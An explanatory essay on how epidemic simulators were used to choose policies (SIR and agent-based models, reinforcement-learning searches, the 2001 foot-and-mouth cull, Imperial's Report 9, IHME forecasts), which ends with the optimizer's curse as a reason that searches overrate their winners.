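# What pandemic modeling teaches about agents that optimize against imperfect simulators

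## Epidemic simulators and the policies tested in them

An epidemic model is a set of mathematical rules for how an infection moves through a population. Researchers run the rules on a computer, once with schools open and once with schools closed, for example, and compare the results. Used this way, the model is a simulator that predicts the consequences of actions nobody has taken yet. Governments relied on such simulators throughout the COVID-19 pandemic, and several research groups have since used machine-learning programs to search them for the best response. Everyone involved knows the simulators are wrong in places. How those errors affect the choice of action is a practical problem in public health, and engineers who train AI agents in simulated environments face a similar one.

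### The SIR model

The classic epidemic simulator dates from 1927 and sorts a population into three groups, or compartments. Susceptible people (S) can catch the disease, infectious people (I) can pass it on, and recovered people (R) can do neither. With each group written as a fraction of the population, three equations give the change per day:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the fraction of infectious people who recover each day, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days. The product SI relies on the strong assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

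At the start of an outbreak, when almost everyone is susceptible, one case infects an average of β people a day for 1/γ days, which gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ. As people become immune, the average number infected by each case falls to the effective reproduction number, Re = R0 × S, where S is the fraction of the population still susceptible. Infections grow while Re is above 1 and shrink once it is below 1.

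*Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2021) uses R0 = 3 and an infectious period of 14 days, which it treats as roughly right for early COVID-19. If one person in every ten thousand is infectious at the start, infections at first grow by a seventh per day (β − γ = 3/14 − 1/14), doubling about every five days. After a month, 1% of the population is infectious. The epidemic peaks after ten weeks, with 30% of the population infectious at once. The peak comes when S has fallen to one third, because Re is then 3 × 1/3 = 1. People who are infectious at the peak go on infecting others, so by the end about 94% of the population has had the disease.

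Non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as closing schools or limiting gatherings) reduce contact. Morris and colleagues represent them by multiplying β by a number between 0 (no transmission) and 1 (normal life). Holding that number at 0.5 for the whole epidemic lowers R0 to 1.5 and the peak from 30% to about 6%. The weakness of this simple policy test is that the 0.5 is an input. The equations contain nothing about schools, so someone has to decide, from data or by judgment, how much transmission a given closure prevents.

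### Compartments and individuals

Modelers extend the SIR model by adding compartments. An SEIR model, for example, adds an "exposed" compartment for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 compartments, including separate ones for patients in intensive care and for five levels of vaccine protection. These models treat people in the same compartment as interchangeable, however many compartments there are.

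Agent-based models drop that simplification and simulate individuals, each with a home, perhaps a workplace, and a set of contacts. Infection passes from one simulated person to another with some probability, so researchers run the same model many times with different random seeds and look at the whole spread of results, as *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some questions need this level of detail. *Reflections On Epidemiological Modeling To Inform Policy During The COVID-19 Pandemic* (Jit, Ainslie and colleagues) mentions a Belgian model with household structure that researchers used to study "household bubbles". The three SIR equations cannot represent that policy because they contain no households.

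The detail in agent-based models requires more data and computing time. Most of the Western European teams that Jit and colleagues describe used compartmental models, which gave answers faster. Agent-based models vary widely in scale. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026), a review of machine-learning studies, describes one with 500 simulated people on a grid and another with more than ten million. Extra detail helps where someone has measured it, but each rule about who meets whom needs a number, and the modeler has to guess that number where no data exist.

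### What officials can see

Nobody observes I directly, because many infected people have mild symptoms or none, and those who fall ill take time to seek a test or reach a hospital. Jit and colleagues report that real-time analyses in March 2020 estimated that the UK had more than 100,000 COVID-19 cases, when the official count was 6,000.

A simple formula captures most of the difficulty. van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, write the measured signal as

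y(t) = p × I(t − d)

where p is the fraction of infections that shows up in the signal and d is the delay in days. For hospital occupancy they use p = 0.073 and d = 14. Put that delay into the epidemic above. In its early phase, infections multiply by about seven in 14 days, so this morning's hospital figures describe an epidemic one seventh the size of the one now under way. Deaths lag further still. Fast public testing might cut the delay to two days, though with an unknown p.

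An unknown p does little harm if it stays constant, because the trend is still visible. But p changes. A government that expands testing will find more cases even if infections are flat, and Memon and colleagues stress that policy changes the measurements as well as the disease. Surveys can be distorted too. Memon and colleagues cite a national study in Kenya in which 12% of people reported not wearing masks, while direct observation put the figure near 90%.

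### Policies, objectives and search

A policy is a rule or schedule for choosing actions, given the observations so far. "Close schools whenever more than 1,000 COVID-19 patients are in intensive care" is a policy. To compare policies, researchers need an objective, a single number that scores the outcome. Morris and colleagues use the height of the epidemic's peak, which a policy should make as low as possible.

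Iannucci and colleagues score policies on both illness and restrictions. Every occupied intensive-care bed adds one penalty point per day, occupancy above 5,000 beds adds a huge penalty, and restrictions add more points the stricter they are and the longer they last. Under the middle of their three weightings, the tenth straight day of full lockdown adds as many points as 4,000 occupied beds. They call this cost function illustrative and invite users to change it. Weighting lockdown days differently against hospital beds would produce a different "best" policy from the same simulator.

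Choosing a policy with a simulator means scoring candidates against an objective and taking the best one. People can do this by hand. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2023) reviews 17 rounds of work by the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group that convened modeling teams to make projections for public health agencies. Such scenario designs are small, often four scenarios in a two-by-two grid. Only nine of the 17 rounds compared interventions, and the rest varied things outside anyone's control, such as new variants.

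A computer can score many more candidate policies. One of the two methods that Iannucci and colleagues built searches for three levels of intensive-care occupancy at which to tighten restrictions, first from none to mild, then to a partial lockdown, and then to a full one. Their program runs the simulator 25 times for each of thousands of combinations of these levels and keeps the best combination.

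Their other method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward as its guide. The version they use, Q-learning, keeps a table. Each entry Q(g, a) estimates the total future reward from choosing restriction level a when occupancy lies in band g. After each simulated ten-day block the program corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(g, a) ← Q(g, a) + α [ r + δ × max Q(g′, a′) − Q(g, a) ]

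Here r is the reward from those ten days and g′ is the band in which occupancy ends up. The maximum is the best estimate for any action a′ available from that band. The discount δ gives later rewards a little less weight, and α sets the size of the correction. An entry goes up if its choice turned out better than estimated. With 200 bands and four restriction levels, the table has 800 entries and can represent 4 to the power of 200 different policies, a 121-digit number and too many for any program to try. At every decision, this program makes 80,000 practice runs for each of 25 plausible settings of the simulator's parameters.

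Training on that scale has to happen in a simulator. A real government would make only 30 decisions over the 300 days of the study. When Iannucci and colleagues let Q-learning learn from those 30 alone, it reacted late and did worse than the historical policy. Experimenting on a live population would also be unethical, as Bolshov and Chumachenko point out.

Picking from four scenarios, scanning thousands of thresholds and training a Q-table are therefore the same operation at different strengths, because each takes the highest score from a set of candidates and the sets differ in size. A minister with four options can also reject the top scorer because something about it looks odd, whereas Q-learning uses only the score. Jit and colleagues report that modelers rarely recommended a policy outright, and that some policymakers weighed the projections against economic and logistical concerns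 that the models left out.

### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

A simulator's parameter values can be wrong, which is called parameter error. Runge and colleagues use R0 values of 2.2 and 3.0 to illustrate the uncertainty a modeler might face. In the SIR model, about 19% of the population is infected at the peak when R0 is 2.2, compared with 30% when it is 3.0. A health service that planned for the lower value but faced the higher one would run out of beds. Better data can correct parameter error without any change to the model's equations.

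Structural misspecification is an error in the form of the simulator that no choice of parameters can fix. For example, the term γI in the SIR model means that infectious people recover at the same rate however long they have been ill. If the average infectious period is 14 days, 13% of people in the model recover within the first two days and another 14% are still infectious after four weeks. In most real infections, the durations cluster much more closely around the average.

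The assumption that people recover at a constant rate γ matters when someone uses the model to test the isolation of patients. Isolation cuts infectious periods short, so it helps most when a few people would otherwise stay infectious for a very long time. The simulator has far more of these people than the real population does, which makes isolation look better in the simulator than it would prove in practice. Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, found that the standard form gives overoptimistic predictions about isolation even when the parameter estimates are reliable. Changing γ doesn't fix this, because it moves the average infectious period without changing the shape of the distribution. The equations themselves have to change, for instance by making people pass through several infectious stages in sequence. More recently,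 *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* reports that the same assumption can severely overstate how controllable COVID-19 variants are.

The standard form can also make control look harder than it is. Wearing and colleagues describe a case of this with a long latent period, a fixed quarantine and little isolation. So a planner cannot correct for the bias by marking every result down by a fixed amount.

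### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast predicts what will happen, such as hospital admissions doubling in the next two weeks. A scenario projection estimates what would happen under stated assumptions, such as how high admissions would peak if every adult were offered a booster this autumn. Forecasts of COVID-19 were generally useful for only a few weeks ahead, according to Jit and colleagues. Scenario projections can reach further because they make assumptions about whatever is hardest to predict, and they remain useful as long as those assumptions hold. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* found that the hub's scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before unforeseen variants invalidated key assumptions.

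Choosing a policy requires conditional predictions of what would happen under different actions. Accurate forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem that a model can make such predictions. Memon and colleagues point out that a model can predict the next few weeks accurately even if its structural assumptions are wrong. A forecast only has to be right about what happens under the measures actually in force.

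Policies also differ in whether they respond to events. An open-loop policy fixes its schedule in advance, like a lockdown planned to run from day 40 to day 68 whatever happens. A feedback policy, like the intensive-care thresholds above, adjusts to measurements. *Optimal social distancing in epidemic control* treats open-loop plans as a tool for preparedness and says that an epidemic already under way needs feedback.

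Feedback may make a simulator's errors matter less, because a policy that adjusts to hospital data can correct itself. Van Heusden and colleagues designed a feedback rule from a crude approximation of an epidemic model. The rule kept the simulated epidemic under control across values of R0 from 1.04 to 5.18 and average times to hospital admission from 4 to 28 days, and they report similar results in models with a different structure. All of these epidemics were simulated, however, and the design assumes that the strictest measures available are enough to stop the spread.

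### Scores in the simulator and results in the world

Iannucci and colleagues fitted their simulator to intensive-care data from England. To check it, they entered the measures the government took between August 2020 and June 2021, and the average simulated curve followed the real one closely. Then they let their two programs choose the measures instead. Both programs ended the 300 days with a much lighter load on intensive care than England had experienced.

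The check is worth having, but it covers one policy, the one England followed, and it uses the same data that set the simulator's parameters. The patients whom the programs kept out of intensive care exist only in the simulator. For any policy one can write

score in the simulator = result in the world + the simulator's error for that policy

and replaying history gives some idea of the last term for the historical policy alone. It could be quite different for a policy that no country has tried, particularly if the simulator leaves out something like people cutting their own contacts when they see cases rise. If the error differs enough between two policies, the simulator will rank them in the wrong order, which is known as model exploitation when a search then picks the worse one.

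*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) reports that most earlier studies of reinforcement learning for epidemics never compared their simulators with real outbreaks. But Bolshov and Chumachenko found some comparison to past epidemics in most of the 13 studies they reviewed. All 13 report that the learned policies beat the alternatives, and the reviewers want such policies tested during live outbreaks before anyone relies on them. Until then, it is unclear how much of a policy's high score reflects how well it would work in the real world and how much comes from the simulator's errors.

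## What happened when governments acted on epidemic models

A government that follows a simulator's ranking of policies sees only how the top-ranked one performs, so people can argue for decades about whether the ranking was right. Britain has had such an argument since 2001, when officials slaughtered the livestock on thousands of farms with no confirmed infection, partly because epidemic models favored it.

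### The 2001 foot-and-mouth cull

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. Countries that have it lose much of their export trade in livestock, so countries without it try to stamp out every outbreak. The British outbreak came to light on 19 February 2001 at an abattoir in Essex. *Parallels, differences and lessons* (Sumption, Knight-Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that at least 57 farms already had the virus by the time a laboratory confirmed it. The government's contingency plan had assumed ten infected farms.

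The traditional response was to ban livestock movements and slaughter the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms that a vet judged likely to have caught the infection. This required vets, and the state service had 213 when the outbreak began. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) shows that growth in the number of vets lagged behind growth in the number of infected farms until April. Slaughter ran late, and on 23 March the government set a new target of 24 hours for slaughter on infected farms. It also added a new policy, which became known as the contiguous cull, of slaughter within 48 hours on every farm that shared a boundary with an infected one.

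The case for it is easiest to see in the simulator that researchers at Edinburgh and Cambridge built during the epidemic. It treats each farm as a unit. In its basic form, an infectious farm i infects a susceptible farm j at the rate

(sheep on j × S_sheep + cattle on j × S_cattle) × (sheep on i × T_sheep + cattle on i × T_cattle) × K(distance)

S is how easily an animal of that species catches the virus, T is how readily it passes the virus on, and K is a curve that falls with the distance between the farms. Because K is highest at short range, the neighbors of an infected farm face the greatest risk of infection. Culling the livestock on a neighboring farm may remove an undetected infection. It also stops that farm from catching the virus later and passing it on, which helps in the simulator even if the farm was healthy. The objective counted every farm that lost its livestock to disease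 or culling, so a precautionary cull could score well only if it saved more farms than it emptied.

A team at Imperial College London reached similar advice with a different model. *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* (2001), the team's first published analysis, predicted that faster slaughter would slow the epidemic, but that controlling it quickly would require culling or vaccination in a ring around each outbreak. It predicted that culling would be more effective than vaccination. A minister later told Parliament that the results of these two models and a third, Interspread, were "broadly consistent" (Hansard, 2002).

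Some of the strongest opposition came from the vets who knew the virus best. Alex Donaldson ran the Pirbright laboratory, which diagnosed the outbreak, and sat with his colleague Paul Kitching on the government's science group, where four teams of modelers did most of the talking. In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016), Donaldson accepts the 24-hour rule but calls the contiguous cull a serious mistake. He objects that Imperial's model ignored which species a farm kept, although species differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how much it takes to infect them. The model also assumed that a whole herd became infected at once and then shed virus at the maximum rate until slaughter. That exaggerates the danger from a newly infected farm, and therefore the benefit of culling animals on neighboring farms.

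The point about species applies to Imperial's early model but not to the Edinburgh and Cambridge model, which has separate terms for sheep and cattle. Imperial's team soon supplied evidence for it. In *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies*, published that October, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson found that a farm's mix of species, number of animals and number of separate land parcels were central to explaining regional differences in the epidemic.

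Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, describe the cull as the work of "unvalidated predictive models", abused "in the interests of scientific opportunism". The claim about motives is hard to test, but the critics also have an argument from timing. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, conclude that the movement ban and traditional slaughter had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. A review quoted by Christley, Mort and colleagues (2013), in *Wrong, but Useful*, puts the peak in new infections between 19 and 21 March and the peak in reported cases on 26 March. The cull started on 27 or 29 March, depending on the account. On the evening of 21 March, Roy Anderson of Imperial told BBC viewers that infections would not peak for many weeks, though the delay in reporting meant that nobody could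 have seen the peak that evening.

The dates rule out the contiguous cull as the cause of the epidemic's initial decline. The cull may still have helped afterward, because the epidemic lasted until the end of September, months after its peak. The same review says that the models had shown fairly early that the traditional policy, as previously carried out, could not prevent a very large epidemic.

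David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, used a graph to defend the models before a parliamentary committee. Imperial's team had drawn three projections from data up to 29 March, and the one that included the cull was close to the case numbers that followed. "The prediction was not too bad," King said. That is a fair description but, like the replay of England's COVID-19 measures, the match tests only the policy the country followed, because the epidemics in the other two projections never happened.

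The modelers published their fullest reply eight years later. In *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) fitted a version of the Edinburgh and Cambridge simulator to the 2001 data and simulated the epidemic under different policies. The simulated rows below are averages over many runs.

| Farms culled around each infected farm | Farms losing livestock | Duration (days) |
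|---|---|---|
| Real epidemic | 10,598 | 220 |
| No contiguous farms | 13,145 | 346 |
| Contiguous farms at lowest risk | 11,405 | 234 |
| Contiguous farms picked at random | 10,413 | 208 |
| All contiguous farms | 9,223 | 195 |
| All farms within 0.8 km instead | 11,125 | 137 |

In this simulator, even a poorly targeted cull is better than none. The real cull was poorly targeted, because it fell mostly on small sheep farms although farms with cattle were at higher risk, and the virus may have been present on only a few percent of the farms that officials culled as a precaution. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that poor targeting caused between 1,000 and 2,000 more farms to lose their animals. The best policy also depends on the objective. Culling every farm within 0.8 km of an infected one ends the epidemic almost two months sooner than culling all contiguous farms, but about 1,900 more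 farms lose their animals.

It is unclear how much this settles. The simulator descends from one of those that supported the cull, so it is hardly an independent check, and its runs vary widely. Without contiguous culling, its 95% interval is 9,499 to 16,188 farms, which includes the real total of 10,598. The real epidemic therefore looks like a plausible run of the simulator with no contiguous cull, at least on the number of farms. The duration supports the modelers slightly more, since the real epidemic lasted 220 days, just below the interval of 229 to 529 days for that policy.

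The University of Warwick's *Impact* page about its foot-and-mouth research makes a larger claim. It calls the contiguous cull "highly effective" and says that more than three times as many farms would have suffered if officials had culled only infected ones. That comparison can't show what the contiguous cull added, because it also removes the dangerous-contact culls, which were part of the traditional policy that the critics supported.

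The modelers also checked the simulator farm by farm in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008), and found that it correctly picked out only 5 to 15% of the farms that reported infection. Two runs of the simulator agree with each other about as poorly, so much of the mismatch is chance, and the modelers take the result as support for the model. The simulator did worse than it should have at predicting which farms officials would cull. So it may describe the spread of the virus quite well and still poorly predict what a culling order leads to.

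The cull also destroyed some of the evidence that could have settled the question. In *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007) had to assume that farms culled without a diagnosis were not infectious. But the value of culling a healthy-looking farm depends on how often such farms were about to infect others.

The infection formula also does not include vets. Culling teams rarely met the 24- and 48-hour targets. In the 2009 simulations, meeting those targets and culling every contiguous farm would have saved about 1,750 more farms. Donaldson argues that the contiguous cull pulled scarce vets away from more urgent work. If he is right, the policy did harm that the formula could not represent, however well the modelers chose its parameters.

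### Imperial College's Report 9

Neil Ferguson, one of Imperial's foot-and-mouth modelers, led its COVID-19 team in 2020. On 16 March the team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, better known as Report 9. The report used an agent-based simulator, originally written for pandemic influenza, in which people mix at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. For the main runs, the team assumed an R0 of 2.4 and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

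In the model, with no response, 81% of the population caught the virus, and about 510,000 people died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Simple multiplication gives most of the British figure. If 81% of roughly 65 million people are infected, that is 53 million infections, and if 0.9% of those are fatal, about 475,000 people die.

Ferguson's team modeled two kinds of response. "Mitigation" meant isolating cases, quarantining their households and having people over 70 keep their distance from others. It cut deaths by half and peak demand for hospital care by two thirds, which still left about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and at least eight times as many intensive-care patients as the country could treat. "Suppression" added distancing by the whole population, with schools and universities closed if necessary, to push the reproduction number below 1. It kept demand within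 reach of hospital capacity, but the epidemic returned whenever the measures ended, so the country would have to maintain or reimpose them until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later.

Ferguson and colleagues estimated 510,000 deaths if governments did nothing and people did not change their behavior on their own, a scenario they called unlikely. The figure was a baseline for measuring the other scenarios, not a forecast, but newspapers often printed it without the condition.

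The simulator did not include contact tracing or people becoming more cautious as deaths rose. The effects of the measures were inputs, as in the simple SIR model. For example, the team specified that distancing by the whole population would reduce contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. A later sensitivity study of the code found that its death totals depended heavily on a small number of such inputs. The team also said that it was not considering the economic or ethical implications of either strategy.

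On the day Report 9 came out, the British government asked people to avoid non-essential contact. It ordered a lockdown a week later. It is hard to say how much the report influenced these decisions, because ministers were already getting advice from several modeling groups. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023) describes how the government's peacetime modeling committee had become an operational one, SPI-M-O, which included members of Imperial's team. *Epidemiological models and COVID-19* argues more broadly that models became the main guide for political decisions in the first months because better evidence did not exist.

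By the end of 2023 the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). The UK had three lockdowns and a vaccine, so this total can't test the projection of 510,000 deaths if nobody reacted, though critics often compare the two. The total is close to the 250,000 deaths projected under the mitigation scenario, but that is little evidence for the projection, since Britain did not follow that scenario. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* concludes that the most influential early models did not accurately describe the real course of the pandemic, and sensibly recommends using models to supplement empirical analysis rather than replace it. But that conclusion doesn't show that the 510,000 projection was wrong, because people did react.

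The UK's official inquiry reached a very different judgment about the spring of 2020. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), it describes the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". It finds that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 undoubtedly saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. The inquiry mainly criticizes ministers for acting slowly, and its findings offer little support for the popular story that a frightening model rushed them into action.

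The inquiry also estimates that delaying the first lockdown by a week led to about 23,000 more deaths in the first wave. When infections double about every five days, as they do early in the SIR example, they more than double in a week. Nobody observed a lockdown that began a week earlier, so this estimate also comes from a model. It depends on how much of the fall in infections the model attributes to the legal order rather than to people who had already begun staying at home. The inquiry has in effect used one counterfactual projection to judge how officials responded to another.

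### The IHME's death forecasts

Ten days after Report 9, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center at the University of Washington, published forecasts for every US state. It expected about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths nationally over the following four months, with a 95% interval from 38,000 to 162,000. IHME made the forecasts to tell hospitals how many beds and ventilators they would need and when. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, cited them at press briefings as the administration extended its distancing guidelines through April.

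The IHME assumed that states would adopt distancing measures and keep them in place, and forecast what would then happen.

The first version had no susceptible or infectious people in it. It fitted a curve to the total number of deaths so far:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. The final death toll is p, the day of the peak is β, and α sets how steep the curve is. Deaths per day are the slope of this curve:

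(pα/√π) × exp(−α²(t − β)²)

That is a bell curve, symmetrical around β. Its growth rate is −2α²(t − β), which drops by the same amount every day. The rate reaches zero at the peak and keeps dropping, so deaths then fall by a larger percentage each day. Most states had data only from the rising side when the IHME made its first forecasts. The predicted fall came from the formula, and Wuhan's experience helped estimate when the peak would arrive.

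An epidemic under partial control may decline more slowly than it grew. Suppose distancing holds the reproduction number at 0.9 and people stay infectious for 14 days on average. In the SIR model, infections then shrink by 0.7% a day and are still at 86% of their peak three weeks after it. A bell curve that took three weeks to climb from a tenth of its peak to the top would be back at a tenth three weeks later. Data from before the peak may fit both curves equally well, even though the curves imply very different numbers of deaths.

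In early April the IHME lowered its central estimate to about 60,000 deaths by early August. The United States passed 60,000 before the end of April. In many states daily deaths had leveled off or were falling slowly, while the IHME had projected a steep drop. In early May the IHME switched to a hybrid model that included a compartmental model of transmission, and its forecast for early August rose to about 134,000.

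The IHME model's prediction intervals were unreliable even one day ahead. *Learning as we go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the next-day forecasts for each state with the recorded deaths. The initial model's 95% intervals, which should miss about 5% of the time, missed as much as 70% of the time. Later updates captured more of the outcomes, but apparently because the IHME had widened the intervals, since the central estimates were no more accurate.

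Part of the trouble is that such an interval measures only the uncertainty about p, α and β, assuming that deaths follow a bell curve. It doesn't include the possibility that they follow some other pattern. Fitting the wrong kind of curve is structural misspecification, and it makes a forecast overconfident as well as wrong. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell had warned in *Caution Warranted* (2020), while the first version was still in use, against basing policy on a fitted curve that doesn't model transmission.

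People still disagree about how harmful the forecasts were. Hospitals needed numbers for their own state within days, and the IHME provided them when few others did. A hospital that prepared for too many patients in early April lost money and canceled operations. A governor who planned to reopen in May because the curve showed deaths close to zero by June took a much bigger risk, relying on the part of the forecast with the least data behind it.

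### Scoring a projection that prompts action

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argue that COVID-19 forecasting failed in general because of poor data, wrong assumptions, high sensitivity to small changes in the inputs, groupthink, and a habit of considering only one kind of harm. Their remedies include publishing full probability distributions, checking models continually against outcomes, and counting the damage done by lockdowns as well as by the virus. Cripps and Tanner had also worked on the evaluation of the IHME's intervals.

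Modelers answer that much of this criticism treats scenarios as forecasts, when their purpose is to inform a response. Jit and colleagues quote the mathematical biologist Nina Fefferman, who said that in an ideal world every prediction of an outbreak "would end up failing", because people would act on it and prevent the outbreak.

A little algebra shows why such projections are so hard to score. Let Y0 be the number of deaths if the government does nothing and Y1 the number if it acts. A modeler projects Y0, the government takes fright and acts, and the world delivers Y1. The gap between the projection and the outcome is then

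projection − Y1 = (projection − Y0) + (Y0 − Y1)

The gap between projected and actual deaths is the sum of the model's error and the number of lives the action saved, and only that sum is observable. If the projection was 500,000 and 100,000 people died, the action may have saved 400,000 lives, the model may have been 400,000 too high, or the truth may be anywhere in between. Supporters and critics of lockdowns can therefore argue over the same numbers for years without either side having to concede. The same problem applies to the US projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in 2014 and to models of university reopening in 2020.

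Modelers answer that a projection can prove too high because people heed the warning. This is correct about the 510,000 deaths in Report 9, but Ioannidis and colleagues are right to fault the IHME forecasts. Those forecasts already assumed distancing, and deaths exceeded the central estimates, whereas heeding a warning should push deaths below the projection. The modelers' answer is even weaker for the next-day intervals, because COVID-19 usually takes weeks to kill, so a governor's response to a forecast could hardly change the next day's deaths.

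Jit and colleagues suggest other ways to judge scenario work, including whether policymakers found it useful ("valorization success") and whether the modelers followed good practice. Usefulness is a risky standard on its own. The foot-and-mouth models met it easily because the government adopted the policy they supported, but we can't infer from this whether the cull saved farms. Christley and colleagues, who interviewed scientists and officials about livestock epidemics, argue that a model's authority sometimes comes mostly from its function in the political setting. The review they quote comes close to this view of the contiguous cull, listing its main advantages as simpler decisions and easier management in a time of chaos.

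Christley and colleagues also found that modelers were more candid in interviews than in their published papers. One paper presented the national farm data as an unusual opportunity, but a modeler told the interviewers that the coordinates in such databases could place a farm in the middle of the North Sea.

Even when epidemiologists can't test a scenario's headline number, they can check its assumed death rate and the early growth of infections, which the government's later decisions barely affect. Report 9 has a mixed record on these checks. British infections in March 2020 were growing faster than its R0 of 2.4 implies, so the report was too optimistic on that point. Modelers can also wait and score whichever scenario came closest to the measures that governments took. Forecast hubs set up later in the pandemic made it routine to record predictions in advance.

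### Decisions the models supported well

Report 9's main comparison could hold despite large errors. Simulated demand for intensive care peaked at more than 30 times capacity with no response and at least eight times capacity under mitigation. If the team had overestimated severe illness by a factor of two and the health service had then doubled its beds, demand under mitigation would still have been at least twice the supply. A minister therefore did not need an accurate death toll to judge whether mitigation would protect the hospitals.

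The case for the contiguous cull depended much more on the accuracy of the simulators. In the 2009 reconstruction, culling random neighbors reduced the number of farms lost by about a fifth compared with culling none, which is less than the variation between runs. The advantage also depended on how easily and how far the virus spread. With a low enough transmission rate, the best policy in the same simulator was to cull no neighbors. The contiguous cull increased losses by a farm or two for outbreaks starting in Surrey or Norfolk, but saved about 3,200 farms on average for those starting in Cumbria. Tildesley and colleagues conclude that culling too little is far more dangerous than culling too much. That is true by their measure, the number of farms lost, but the measure leaves out public disgust and the trade-off with vaccination.

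Models also helped with questions about the present and the near future. Jit and colleagues credit them with a decisive part in policy when vaccines arrived and when the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants emerged. Officials then faced a limited set of choices, such as whom to vaccinate first or whether to delay reopening, and had fresh data on hospital admissions and the variants. This judgment comes from modelers reviewing their own field, so it deserves somewhat less weight, but these questions were easier than predicting how many people would die by August.

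Good advice also depended on how modelers and officials worked together. Jit and colleagues call two-way communication critical, and say that modelers without direct access to policymakers sometimes could not tell how their results had been used. *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) examined how several countries used models in their COVID-19 responses and found that many of the networks between scientists and governments had been improvised. There is still no international standard for how modeled evidence should guide policy in a health crisis. European modelers have also reported that they usually received case records almost in real time but often lacked current data on people's contacts and behavior. Those data matter because comparing lockdowns with milder measures depends most on simulating changes in behavior correctly.

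Modelers also have to trade some accuracy for speed. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* quotes Chris Whitty, later England's chief medical officer, as valuing one paper that is 80% right before a decision above ten that are 95% right afterwards, provided its limitations are clear. The Royal Society's inquiry into the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak was stricter, concluding that it is not satisfactory to rely on models developed during an outbreak. But in 2020, Ferguson's team was adapting an influenza simulator while COVID-19 spread.

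## Why optimization finds a simulator's errors

Suppose a health ministry uses a simulator to score 100 policies that would all work equally well. The simulator's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The ministry picks the policy with the highest score. Because the policies are equally good, this is the one the simulator overrates most, by an average of about 2.5 points. If the ministry had scored only 10 policies, the average error of the top scorer would be about 1.5 points.

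This simulator gives an unbiased score to any policy the ministry names in advance. Bias arises when the ministry uses the scores to choose a policy.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out in a few lines, compares the winner W with the policy B that is truly best. W's score is at least as high as B's, because W won. W's true value is no higher than B's, because B is the best. Therefore

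score(W) − value(W) ≥ score(B) − value(B)

B was the best policy before anyone ran the simulator, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the winner's overrating, must therefore average at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever change which policy wins.

The winner may still be a good choice. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the estimate is over-optimistic but the decision is not necessarily wrong. The ministry with 100 equally good policies loses nothing by adopting the top scorer, but it may run badly short of ventilators if it trusts the projected peak and sends its spares elsewhere.

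When policies differ in quality, errors can also make a worse policy score highest. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with errors of standard deviation 1. With a spacing of 1 point, the best option scores highest 73% of the time, and the top score is 0.54 too high on average. With a spacing of 2 points, those figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because its simulation model contained a mistake.

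Comparing more policies makes the overrating worse, though slowly if the errors are normally distributed. The figures below, from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, assume that the policies are equally good and their errors are independent.

| Policies scored | Average overrating of the winner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |
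| 10 billion | 6.45 |

For n policies, the average cannot exceed √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Iannucci and colleagues' Q-table can represent 4²⁰⁰ policies, and even for that many the limit is only about 24 standard deviations.

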